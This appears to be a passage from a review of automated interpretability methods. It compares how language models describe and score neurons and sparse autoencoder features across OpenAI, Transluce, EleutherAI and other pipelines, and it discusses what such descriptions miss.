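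The test is a more likely cause. Fuzzing and detection use random inactive texts, so a precise description scores little better than a vague one. In an example from He and colleagues, Neuronpedia's label links a Gemma feature to coding syntax and web development, while their own explainer linked it to the programming language Dart and some of its libraries. A text written from the Dart description activated the feature strongly, but a text about HTML written from Neuronpedia's label didn't activate it at all. The vaguer label could still do well in a detection test, because few random texts are about programming.

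If a more capable explainer mostly improves such details, it should help most in tests that require precision, and the evidence fits this. In Puri and colleagues' comparison, moving from Llama 70B to GPT-4o raised clarity by 0.07 but responsiveness by only 0.02. The large gains reported by He and colleagues also come from texts written from the description.

Some of the ceiling must still come from the features. About a quarter of them have fuzzing scores below 0.68 whether Llama 70B or Claude is the explainer, and a person's descriptions did no better on this test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* also replaced Gemini Flash with GPT-4o mini as the explainer and kept the scorer the same. The reliability of detection scores, where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 and 0.85 for the two subject models, so features that were hard for one explainer tended to be hard for the other. The reliability of fuzzing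 scores was only 0.30 and 0.13, too low to identify which features are hard.

Larger dictionaries may make the explainer's task harder. In EleutherAI's tests, an SAE with 131,000 features per layer scored higher than one with 16,000. Puri and colleagues found the reverse, with clarity falling from 0.57 for an SAE with 16,000 features to 0.46 for one with 65,000. They suspect that larger SAEs split concepts into finer parts that are harder to put into words. If so, a stronger explainer would be most useful for the largest dictionaries, where it also costs the most to run.

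## Are the open descriptions better than GPT-4's, and as good as people's?

Transluce's descriptions of 100 random Llama neurons had an average simulation score of 0.61, while OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons averaged about 0.15. The two evaluations differed in almost every respect except their use of simulation scores.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Transluce, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
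| Descriptions per neuron | one | one each for the highest and lowest activations |
| Explainer | GPT-4 | distilled GPT-4o-mini |
| Selection | revision of a draft | best of 25 candidates |
| Scoring texts | 5 top, 5 random | 20 top, 5 random |
| Simulator | GPT-4 with a prompt | fine-tuned Llama 8B |
| Average score | about 0.15 | 0.61 |

The simulator alone accounts for half of the gap, because the same Transluce descriptions score only 0.38 with a prompted Llama 70B.

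The mix of texts can matter almost as much. Suppose every text has 64 tokens, and a neuron is fully active on three tokens of each top text and never active on random texts. Its description is too broad, so the simulator marks the right three tokens in each top text but also three tokens in each random text. The correlation is 0.70 with OpenAI's five top and five random texts, and 0.89 with Transluce's 20 top and five random texts, even though the description and the simulator's mistakes are the same.

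The effect of the subject model is harder to guess. OpenAI's scores fell as the subject model grew, which should make Llama's scores lower than GPT-2 XL's. But OpenAI also found that training models with different activation functions improved the scores, so Llama's gated neurons may be easier to describe.

### A fairer comparison

Choi and colleagues' test of prompt formats is a fairer comparison because it used the same neurons and the same explainer, GPT-4o-mini, for both formats. Highlighting beat OpenAI's format with both the fine-tuned simulator, tested on 2,000 neurons, and the prompted one, tested on 100.

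Descriptions written in OpenAI's format also scored above OpenAI's published average of 0.151 in this experiment. Highlighting and distillation can't explain that, because these descriptions used neither, and GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to be a much better explainer than GPT-4. A good part of the difference between 0.15 and 0.61 must therefore come from the neurons, the texts and the way Transluce selected and scored descriptions.

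The experiment shows that highlighting helps a small explainer on this score. GPT-4 wrote neither set of descriptions, so the result doesn't establish that Transluce's are better than GPT-4's. Lee and colleagues, who did use GPT-4, found no significant difference between the formats.

They also compared GPT-3.5's descriptions of 3,880 neurons with those GPT-4 had written for OpenAI, using an embedding model to measure similarity. The average similarity was 0.85 with OpenAI's prompt format and 0.88 with plain text followed by a list of active tokens. This comparison is useful for choosing a prompt, but because it uses GPT-4's descriptions as the correct answers, a better description would lose points wherever it differed from GPT-4's.

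A simple, direct test would be to have Transluce's open explainer describe a sample of GPT-2 XL's neurons, then score its descriptions and GPT-4's with the same simulator on new texts. A team could also repeat the audit by Huang and colleagues, because precision and recall are easy to interpret and don't depend on a simulator.

Without such a test, the evidence for the open descriptions is indirect. In Transluce's setup, highlighting, repeated attempts and distillation each raised the scores. Together they probably make up for a weaker explainer, but it is unknown how much better the resulting descriptions are than GPT-4's.

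### One expert against 25 candidates

Transluce's comparison with people is more careful. Four experts each described several random neurons. The one who consistently scored higher, who was also an author of the study, then described 100 neurons from all layers. Each description covered either the neuron's highest or its lowest activations, chosen at random.

The expert saw the same exemplars as the explainer but not its descriptions. The expert could score a draft with the simulator and revise it, and wrote an average of 3.01 descriptions per neuron. The work took six hours, or 3.6 minutes per neuron. The distilled GPT-4o-mini generated 25 candidates per neuron. For both the expert and the model, Choi and colleagues kept the description that scored highest on the validation texts and scored it again on the test texts.

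| Simulator | Expert | Automatic | Automatic description scored higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 8B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 75 of 100 neurons | 0.000000004 |
| Prompted Llama 70B | 0.34 | 0.38 | 65 of 100 neurons | 0.02 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of description were equally good on average.

The fine-tuned simulator in the first row was trained on descriptions by a very similar explainer, so it may predict activations better from that explainer's usual phrases than from a person's. Choi and colleagues added the 70B model, which had no such training, for this reason.

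With the 70B model, the automatic descriptions' lead shrank from 0.06 to 0.04, but it stayed about the same relative to the expert's score, going from 11 percent to 12 percent. If the lead came mainly from familiar wording, it should have shrunk much more. The 0.04 lead is less certain, though. Its p-value of 0.02 implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.07, so the true advantage could be negligible.

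The 70B model also doesn't fully remove the fine-tuned simulator's influence, because the explainer had trained on descriptions that scored well with a simulator of this kind, and the expert revised drafts using its scores. Both tests measure a correlation on mostly top-activating texts, and nobody asked people which descriptions they found more useful.

Two descriptions can differ in score and still tell a reader nearly the same thing. For one neuron that Transluce uses as an example, the automatic description was "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning", with three examples, and scored 0.83. The expert also wrote that the neuron responds to terms related to reinforcement learning, but gave different examples and scored 0.74. This difference of 0.09 is larger than the average lead.

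The machine also had the advantage of more attempts. On the invented best-of-k curve used earlier, with a limit of 0.65, the best of 3 candidates would score 0.51 and the best of 25 would score 0.60. If the real curve is similar, the extra attempts add more to the machine's score than its whole lead over the expert. However, the expert could use each score to improve the next revision, so three expert attempts may do better than three random candidates.

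In other respects, the comparison favoured the humans. Transluce picked the best of four experts, who knew the method well and could optimise for the score. Few people describing neurons by hand would do better. The result is good evidence that the pipeline can replace an expert if the goal is a high simulation score, but weaker evidence that a single description from the explainer is as good as a single description from a person.

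The expert and the explainer also tended to get low scores on the same neurons. Either those neurons have no simple description, or the simulator can't apply accurate descriptions of them.

### When people score higher

By contrast, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2023 that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's. According to their paper's credits, contractors wrote and evaluated the human descriptions, after researchers had tried an early version themselves. Atkinson and Feucht report that people were also better than GPT-4 at the simulator's task.

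In July 2024, an EleutherAI researcher described 35 features of GPT-2, while language models described 350. EleutherAI concluded that the two kinds of description were similar, although the error bars were wide because there were so few human descriptions. It also cautioned that people don't always write with fuzzing and detection scores in mind, so a description that people find good may need a different test.

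Paulo and colleagues later repeated the comparison with human descriptions of 100 features. The table gives median scores.

| Test | Human | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Detection | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Embedding | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Simulation | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

People's descriptions score about the same as the models' on fuzzing and detection, but clearly higher on simulation. There they beat Llama 70B's by 0.07, more than twice the gap between Llama 70B and Llama 8B, which scored 0.26. The middle half of the human scores runs from 0.32 to 0.39, and that of both larger models from 0.28 to 0.32, so the ranges touch only at 0.32.

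These ranges are suspiciously narrow. The middle half of the scores would span only 0.04, yet simulation scores for individual features in the same paper vary from 0.04 to 0.73. The figures may instead be error ranges for the medians, in which case the human lead would still be hard to explain by chance.

If people specify the active tokens more exactly than models do, that precision would raise their simulation scores but mostly not their fuzzing scores, because in fuzzing the tokens are already marked. A tie on fuzzing is therefore weak evidence that the descriptions are equally good.

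Selecting the best of many descriptions is the most likely reason people lost to models on simulation at Transluce but beat them at EleutherAI. EleutherAI's models wrote one description per feature and weren't trained for the score. Transluce's explainer was trained on high-scoring descriptions and then got 25 attempts. OpenAI's result also fits, since GPT-4 revised its descriptions but didn't choose from a large pool. People seem to do better than a model's single attempt, but a model does better than people on a given score when it can make many attempts and keep the one that scores highest. This explanation is plausible, but the studies also used different units and different people, and nobody has tested it directly.

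Two methods from outside this line of work also matched or beat people. Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC, in which a language model summarises the short phrases that activate a unit most. For units in BERT, an older language model, its descriptions scored higher than human ones, but the scoring again used texts written by a language model. MAIA lets a model run its own experiments on units in vision models. On artificial units with known meanings, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those written by people. This evidence is especially useful because people judged the descriptions and the right answers were known, although it covers images, not text.

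### What score counts as chance?

A score of 0.75 is hard to interpret without knowing what a useless description would get. Random descriptions get 0.51 on fuzzing, which is close to chance.

Paulo and colleagues also used a more demanding baseline, an SAE with random weights. The explainer described each feature from real exemplars, but the features were arbitrary directions rather than learned ones. The descriptions still scored 0.55. Even the texts that most activate a random direction can share a word or a topic, because similar tokens have similar vectors.

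The random SAE is the better baseline for judging whether a kind of unit is worth describing. The next table compares both baselines with trained SAEs and neurons. For neurons, "top 32" and "top 256" mean that 32 or 256 neurons count as active on each token.

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Random descriptions of SAE features | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
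| Llama 3.1 8B neurons, top 256 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons, top 32 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 9B neurons, top 256 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B neurons, top 32 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B SAE, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B SAE, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B SAE on MLP outputs, 262,000 features | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B SAE on the residual stream, 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |

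Trained SAEs score 0.73 to 0.81 on fuzzing, which is 0.18 to 0.26 above the random SAE. Gemma's neurons score at most 0.07 above it. Llama's neurons are no better than random directions.

### The conflict over neurons

Finding almost no clear patterns is hard to reconcile with Transluce's database, which covers nearly the same neurons, those of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. In most layers, the most common scores there are close to 0.5 or higher, and even the prompted 70B simulator gave an average of 0.38. Meaningless descriptions should score about zero, so these scores indicate clear patterns.

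The choice of texts could explain most of this. EleutherAI draws its active test texts equally from each tenth of a unit's range of activation strengths. Suppose that a description fits only a share c of these texts and that the scorer never wrongly accepts an inactive one. Since half of all the test texts are inactive, the detection score is

score = (c + 1) / 2

If the description is perfect for the strongest tenth of active texts and useless for the rest, c is 0.1 and the score is 0.55, roughly what Llama's neurons got. The same description could get a simulation score close to 1 in Transluce's test, because all 20 active texts there would come from that tenth.

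Transluce's texts come from much higher in the activation range. If its validation set contained about a third of the million chats and an equal number of web texts, the top 20 would be the strongest 0.003 percent. A neuron could respond to one clear thing in those texts and to a mixture of things everywhere else. Transluce would then find the neuron easy to describe, while EleutherAI would find it nearly impossible, and both results would be correct for the texts they used.

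The exemplars given to the explainer may add to the difference. Transluce's explainer gets only the texts that activate most strongly. EleutherAI's sample also includes weaker ones, which can hide a clear pattern in the strongest texts, as they did with the feature about food.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested the effect of activation strength without written descriptions, by measuring how well a unit's activating texts could be told apart from those of other units. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the texts that activated them most strongly. When the texts came from the whole range of activation strengths, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the features' scores did. This matches what the two groups found, although the test used a different model and only automatic measures.

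The paper also found that many transcoder features match a single neuron in their weights, but the typical such feature is active only about a third as often as its neuron, in a subset of the neuron's contexts. Training a transcoder may therefore improve the descriptions partly by removing activations that don't fit, without finding a new direction. The paper didn't test this on SAEs of the residual stream, which have the highest scores in EleutherAI's table.

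Cutting off weak activations doesn't make neurons equal to features in every respect. The same study looked for a unit that responds to each of 1,500 two-word phrases. For 76 percent of the phrases, the text that most activated the best-matching transcoder feature contained the phrase at the active position. For neurons, the share was close to zero. A catalogue of neurons would have no good entry for most such phrases, however well the explainer worked.

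Neurons can also score low outside EleutherAI's pipeline. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons from their top texts and then classified 20 new texts for each, half of which activated the neuron. Neurons of ordinary dense models scored between 0.565 and 0.667, while those of a model built to have only a few neurons active on each token scored 0.866. The test can evidently give neurons high scores, so the low ones aren't simply due to a bias against neurons. The dense models' neurons scored low even when the explainer saw only top texts, which suggests that the texts used for testing matter more than those used to write the descriptions.

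How each group selected its neurons seems to matter less. Transluce drew its 100 neurons at random, so it didn't pick easy ones. EleutherAI's rule compares a neuron with the others on the same token, not with its own maximum, so it can count activations that are weak for that neuron. But tightening the rule from 256 neurons to 32 raised the fuzzing score by only 0.01 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma.

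Mixing positive and negative activations is another possible cause. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that the input directions that produce a gated neuron's strongest positive and negative activations are nearly unrelated. Transluce described the two signs separately. If EleutherAI pooled them, each neuron's exemplars would have mixed two patterns. Pooling can't explain why Gemma's neurons scored higher than Llama's, since both models' neurons have the same gated design.

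Neuron descriptions could be improved. Even Arora and colleagues, who favour neurons for tracing circuits, call for better automatic descriptions of them.

### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would change one thing at a time. It would use 500 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with positive and negative activations kept apart, 500 SAE features from the same layers and 500 random directions. One explainer would write two descriptions of each, one from top exemplars and one from exemplars of all activation strengths, with one attempt at each description. The same untuned model would score every description by detection and by simulation, once on the texts with the strongest activations and once on texts from the whole range.

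At the Llama 70B prices that Paulo and colleagues reported, with 100 texts per score, the scoring would cost about $250. The results would distinguish between the main explanations:

- **The texts are responsible** if neurons score close to features on the strongest texts, but close to random directions across the whole range, with both detection and simulation.
- **The type of score is responsible** if neurons do well on simulation and badly on detection even when both use the same texts.
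- **Transluce's selection is responsible** if neurons do badly on every test with a single attempt, and improve only when the explainer writes 25 candidates.
- **EleutherAI's treatment of neurons is responsible** if they do well everywhere once the two signs are separate.

The existing evidence points to the texts. The random directions are essential either way, because a neuron's score on its strongest texts means little without a random direction's score to compare it with.

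## What do the descriptions leave out?

Transluce and EleutherAI probably disagree about neurons because a description can fit a neuron's strongest activations but not its weaker ones. Descriptions of SAE features have the same problem, though less severely. They also tend to leave out what distinguishes a feature from similar ones, how it affects the model's output, and whether it depends on text much earlier in a document.

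### Weak activations

One feature on Neuronpedia has two labels, one referring to the term "Delphi" and its variations and the other reading 'starting with "Del"'. The feature is active on 0.105 percent of tokens, which is far more often than ordinary text mentions Delphi. The tokens it promotes, such as "Del", "Delaney" and "deli", also fit the broader label better. An explainer that received only a few of the examples that activate the feature most strongly could easily have written the Delphi label.

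Paulo and colleagues measured how the choice of exemplars affects the median scores of descriptions.

| Exemplars given to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random, from all activations | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each tenth of the range | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Descriptions written from the wider samples score better on fuzzing and detection but worse on embedding, perhaps because the strongest exemplars lead to more concise descriptions, which are easier to match to a text. Some of the gain on fuzzing and detection comes from how those tests choose their active texts. They draw equally from every tenth of the activation range, which gives an advantage to an explainer that saw similar exemplars, as EleutherAI noted in 2024.

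Accuracy falls toward the weaker tenths for every kind of description, and it falls fastest for those based on the strongest exemplars. But those descriptions are better at rejecting inactive texts. An invented example shows how the choice of test can then reverse the ranking:

| | Narrow description | Broad description |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts active texts, strongest tenth | 95% | 90% |
| Accepts active texts, whole range | 60% | 75% |
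| Rejects inactive texts | 95% | 85% |
| Balanced accuracy, strongest tenth | 95% | 87.5% |
| Balanced accuracy, whole range | 77.5% | 80% |

If the feature is active in one text in a thousand, it is active in about 1.2 percent of the texts that the narrow description flags, compared with 0.5 percent of those that the broad one flags. The narrow description would therefore be better for searching a large collection, even though it scores lower on EleutherAI's test.

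The better choice of exemplars depends on the feature. Exemplars from the whole range improved the description of the "buffer" feature, which also responds to "Buffy", but obscured the pattern of the food feature. The detection scores changed even more than the fuzzing scores, rising from 0.74 to 0.93 for "buffer" and falling from 0.89 to 0.54 for food. Writing a description takes little compute compared with scoring it thoroughly, so a pipeline could publish both descriptions of each feature, with the range that each one covers.

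A better explainer may not help much with the weakest activations, because they may have no clear pattern. EleutherAI found in 2024 that weak activations tend to be less related to a feature's main meaning, especially in smaller dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose later tested this without descriptions, using an intruder test in which a person or a language model looks for the one text that doesn't activate a feature among several that do. The intruder was easier to find when the other texts activated the feature strongly, and people's and models' results correlated at 0.84.

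Weak activations can still matter. Choi and colleagues at Transluce acknowledge that they described and scored mostly the strongest activations, so their descriptions don't cover a neuron's full behaviour. They sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker activations, and the neurons with the most influence on an answer could have activations well below the range described. This is a serious limitation for Monitor, whose users read the descriptions to learn why the model gave a particular answer. Transluce planned to extend the descriptions to weaker activations.

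### Near neighbours

To detect an overly broad description, a scorer needs texts that fit the description but don't activate the feature. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the OpenAI paper that EleutherAI's "stop" example comes from, warns that such descriptions can make features seem easier to interpret than they are. The paper also tries descriptions written as short word patterns with wildcards. A program can check these patterns against any amount of text, which makes precision easy to measure, but they can express far less than ordinary English.

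Random inactive texts are a poor test because few of them match the description. Suppose one random text in a hundred contains "stop". The description "the word 'stop'" will then make an average of one mistake per 100 inactive texts, and its balanced accuracy will be 99.5 percent. If the researchers instead choose inactive texts so that half contain "stop" in other phrases, balanced accuracy drops to 75 percent.

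The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, because a larger SAE often has several specific features where a smaller one has a single general feature. One feature for "stop" might become separate features for "don't stop", "bus stop" and "stop talking". A description that mentions only "stop" would fit all three. Paulo and colleagues, citing earlier experiments, report that a significant fraction of descriptions can't distinguish between features with similar dictionary vectors.

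Besides its test with texts that activate similar features, EleutherAI suggested making counterexamples from texts that activate the feature itself, by replacing the active token with a synonym or changing the words around it. Replacing the token with a synonym would show whether the feature responds to the word or to its meaning.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, tested descriptions on sentences that don't activate a feature but resemble ones that do. This exposed errors that other tests had missed. They conclude that existing descriptions are often too broad and often don't account for features with several meanings. Their own method splits a description into components and revises it repeatedly.

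Language models can also write the near misses. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) have a model write some texts that should activate the feature according to its description, and others on closely related subjects that should not. The subject model then processes all of them. If A is the share of the first group that activates the feature and B is the share of the second group that doesn't, then

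input score = 2AB / (A + B)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays low unless both shares are high. A description with A = 1 and B = 0.2 scores 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.6. The researchers measure the feature's activation on every text, so they don't need to assume that a near miss is inactive.

Their system is an agent that revises a description when either share is low. On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, it raised the score from 82.1 to 91.4 percent, while SAGE, an earlier agent, reached 78.3 percent. It used about 758,000 tokens per feature, more than 400 times as many as writing one description with EleutherAI's prompt, although the total also covers output descriptions and the evaluation. Because it uses so many tokens, the method suits a few important features better than a whole dictionary.

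In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that researchers had associated with reasoning. They inserted tokens typical of these features into texts that involve no reasoning and had a language model look for further counterexamples. None of the features they analysed passed as a genuine reasoning feature. A word like "therefore" can activate a feature without any reasoning, and random texts that don't activate the feature would rarely reveal this.

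Delphi can optionally search for inactive texts similar in meaning to the active ones, so two Delphi scores for the same feature may come from tests of very different difficulty. Anyone who publishes a score should state which inactive texts the test used.

### Features that make sense by their effects

Some features are hard to describe from the texts that activate them but easy to describe from their effect on the model's output. EleutherAI found one in Pythia, in a circuit for guessing people's professions from short biographies. It was active on punctuation and function words with nothing obvious in common, and it promoted "her", "she", "herself" and similar tokens. Once the explainer received the list of promoted tokens, it identified the feature as related to female pronouns.

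An ordinary test would still score that description unfairly. The feature is active where a female pronoun may come next, so the active texts need not contain one. To score the description correctly, the scorer would have to predict whether Pythia was about to promote such a pronoun, which is much harder than recognising one.

Paulo and colleagues call a feature an output feature if it causes a property of the model's output that is easy to explain in words. Their example, from layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, makes the model write words associated with reputation. It has no simple description in terms of input and gets a detection score of only 0.6. Describing when it is active would require approximating everything the model computes before layer 32, so it is easier to describe by its effect, which has a single theme. Intervening on the feature also gives causal evidence, which people need if they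 want to use it for steering.

For the intervention score, the subject model continues a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A scorer then judges how probable the description is after each continuation:

S = average over prompts of [ log p(z | steered text) − log p(z | normal text) ]

Here z is the description and p is the scorer's probability. If the description "reputation" has a probability of 0.02 after the steered text and 0.001 after the normal text, that prompt contributes log 20, or about 3.0. A score near zero means the steered text makes the description no more likely than the normal text does.

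A strong enough intervention can make almost any feature look interpretable, because the model may just repeat one word. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal strength. They define strength as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's normal next-token probabilities and the steered ones:

σ = average over prompts of Σ p(t) log( p(t) / q(t) )

The sum is over all possible next tokens t, where p(t) is the token's normal probability and q(t) is its probability under steering. If an intervention changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is about 0.22. If the probabilities don't change, the divergence is zero. For each feature, the researchers adjusted the amplification until the divergence was close to a chosen value.

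The experiment used 40 prompts per feature, each cut off at the first token that activated the feature. The explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, received ten of these prompts, along with the tokens whose probabilities rose most. The other 30 were used for scoring, with continuations of up to eight tokens. Trained features scored higher than random features, and higher with their own descriptions than with descriptions of other features, so the score measures something real.

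In layer 32, the intervention score had a slight negative correlation with the fuzzing score. Many features with low fuzzing scores had effects that were easy to describe, so a feature with a low fuzzing score isn't necessarily meaningless. But the correlation was too weak to predict one score from the other. It nearly disappeared in layer 41 and in early layers, where all intervention scores were low. The experiment excluded features active on fewer than 200 of the 10 million tokens.

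### Describing the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed two ways of describing a feature by its effects, neither of which requires a search for activating texts. One gives the explainer the tokens that the feature promotes directly, the same kind of list that Neuronpedia displays. The other amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose logits change most.

To test each description, they amplified the described feature while the model continued openings such as "I think", then repeated this with two random features. A judge picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For SAE features in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, the judge chose correctly 49 percent of the time with Neuronpedia's labels, 56 percent with descriptions based on the tokens a feature promotes, and 55 percent with descriptions based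 on amplification.

Input-based descriptions predicted activations better than output-based ones. The two output-based methods passed the sentence test for 71 and 74 percent of Transluce's neurons, compared with 90 percent for the published descriptions. Combining all the evidence usually gave the best results on both kinds of test. For example, one feature is active on texts about business and competition, and it promotes the concept of war. Together, these facts suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would convey alone.

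Output-based descriptions can also cover features that have no example texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features with no recorded activations on Neuronpedia and generated up to 1,600 prompts for each from its output tokens and descriptions. Sixty-two percent of the residual-stream features activated on at least one of their prompts, but only 9 percent of those in the MLP layers did. Although a single activation in so many attempts is weak evidence that a description is right, the results show that many supposedly dead features can activate given suitable text.

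How often a feature's input and output descriptions differ depends on how strictly one compares them. In a sample of 100 features, Gur-Arieh and colleagues judged the two descriptions similar for 41 percent. Among 215 features with good descriptions of both kinds, Liu and colleagues found the same meaning in only 29 percent. In another 64 percent, the meanings were related but distinct. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as "Malibu" and "Kauai". In the remaining 7 percent, the meanings had no established connection. One of these features responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

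Whether two meanings are the same or only related is partly subjective. Liu and colleagues treat construction materials and "mortar" as the same concept, but trucks and "freight" as different ones. Still, for a large share of features, a label that describes only the input clearly leaves out something useful.

The list of promoted tokens is least useful for features in early layers. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compared each feature's weights with the model's input and output tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the first layers promoted a coherent group of tokens, but more than half did in the last layer. Coherent groups of input tokens became rare after the first third of the model. Some features may also work mainly by changing which earlier tokens the next layer attends to, which a list of promoted tokens can't show.

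The open projects have only partly adopted these ideas. Neuronpedia's newer methods give the explainer the promoted tokens, but they still produce one label that mixes cause and effect. Liu and colleagues compare their own labels with nine others. Four of the nine came from such a method, and five came from OpenAI's older prompt, which leaves out the promoted tokens. One of those five is "Currency and exchange rates", but the feature also promotes names of countries and nationalities.

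Delphi's documentation describes detection, fuzzing, simulation, surprisal and embedding scores, but no intervention score and no output-based explainer. In 2024, EleutherAI tried adding the tokens a feature promotes to its prompts and saw no significant improvement. But it judged the results by detection and fuzzing, which test descriptions only against inputs, so the experiment was unlikely to show the main benefit of adding those tokens. Transluce's database has no output descriptions either. Choi and colleagues say their pipeline describes what a neuron represents, not how the model uses it.

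### Long contexts

Every pipeline also limits how much text the explainer receives. Neuronpedia's newer method uses 24 tokens around each peak, EleutherAI uses 32, and Transluce's exemplars have up to 65, not counting the chat header. A feature that responds when a text contradicts something said two pages earlier would therefore seem to be active on an ordinary sentence.

Paulo and colleagues leave features that need longer excerpts for future work, because longer excerpts would require either using fewer of them or using a more capable, more expensive explainer. When they varied the length somewhat, the median fuzzing score stayed between 0.74 and 0.76. This shows that most features don't need slightly longer excerpts, but the median could stay the same even if a minority needed much longer ones.

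The recording step may miss some of these features. In the larger Gemma SAE, 15 percent of features were never active on EleutherAI's 256-token texts, compared with 5 percent on texts of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE. But switching to the Pile helped more than using longer texts, so activating most of the missing features seems to depend more on the kind of text than on its length.

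Some features don't depend on context. EleutherAI placed tokens that activate a feature among 19 random ones and found that a substantial share of features in GPT-2's early layers stayed active. Short excerpts are enough to describe these features. A few others respond to a token's position in the text, which an excerpt doesn't show, but they made up less than 0.1 percent of the features in any layer.

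*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses SAEs that give each feature one activation for a whole 128-token text, rather than one per token. The explainer is told to look for a shared topic, style, intent or similar pattern, not a trigger word, and the scorer has to pick out the active texts from a set of four active and four inactive ones. This makes broad properties easier to describe, but 128 tokens is only about a paragraph, and the method doesn't help with features of existing SAEs.

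Researchers could first measure how much context each feature needs by taking a long text that activates it, gradually removing sentences from the beginning, and recording when the activation disappears. This requires only the subject model and the SAE, so it would take little enough compute to run on many features. The explainer could then receive long exemplars only for the features that need them.
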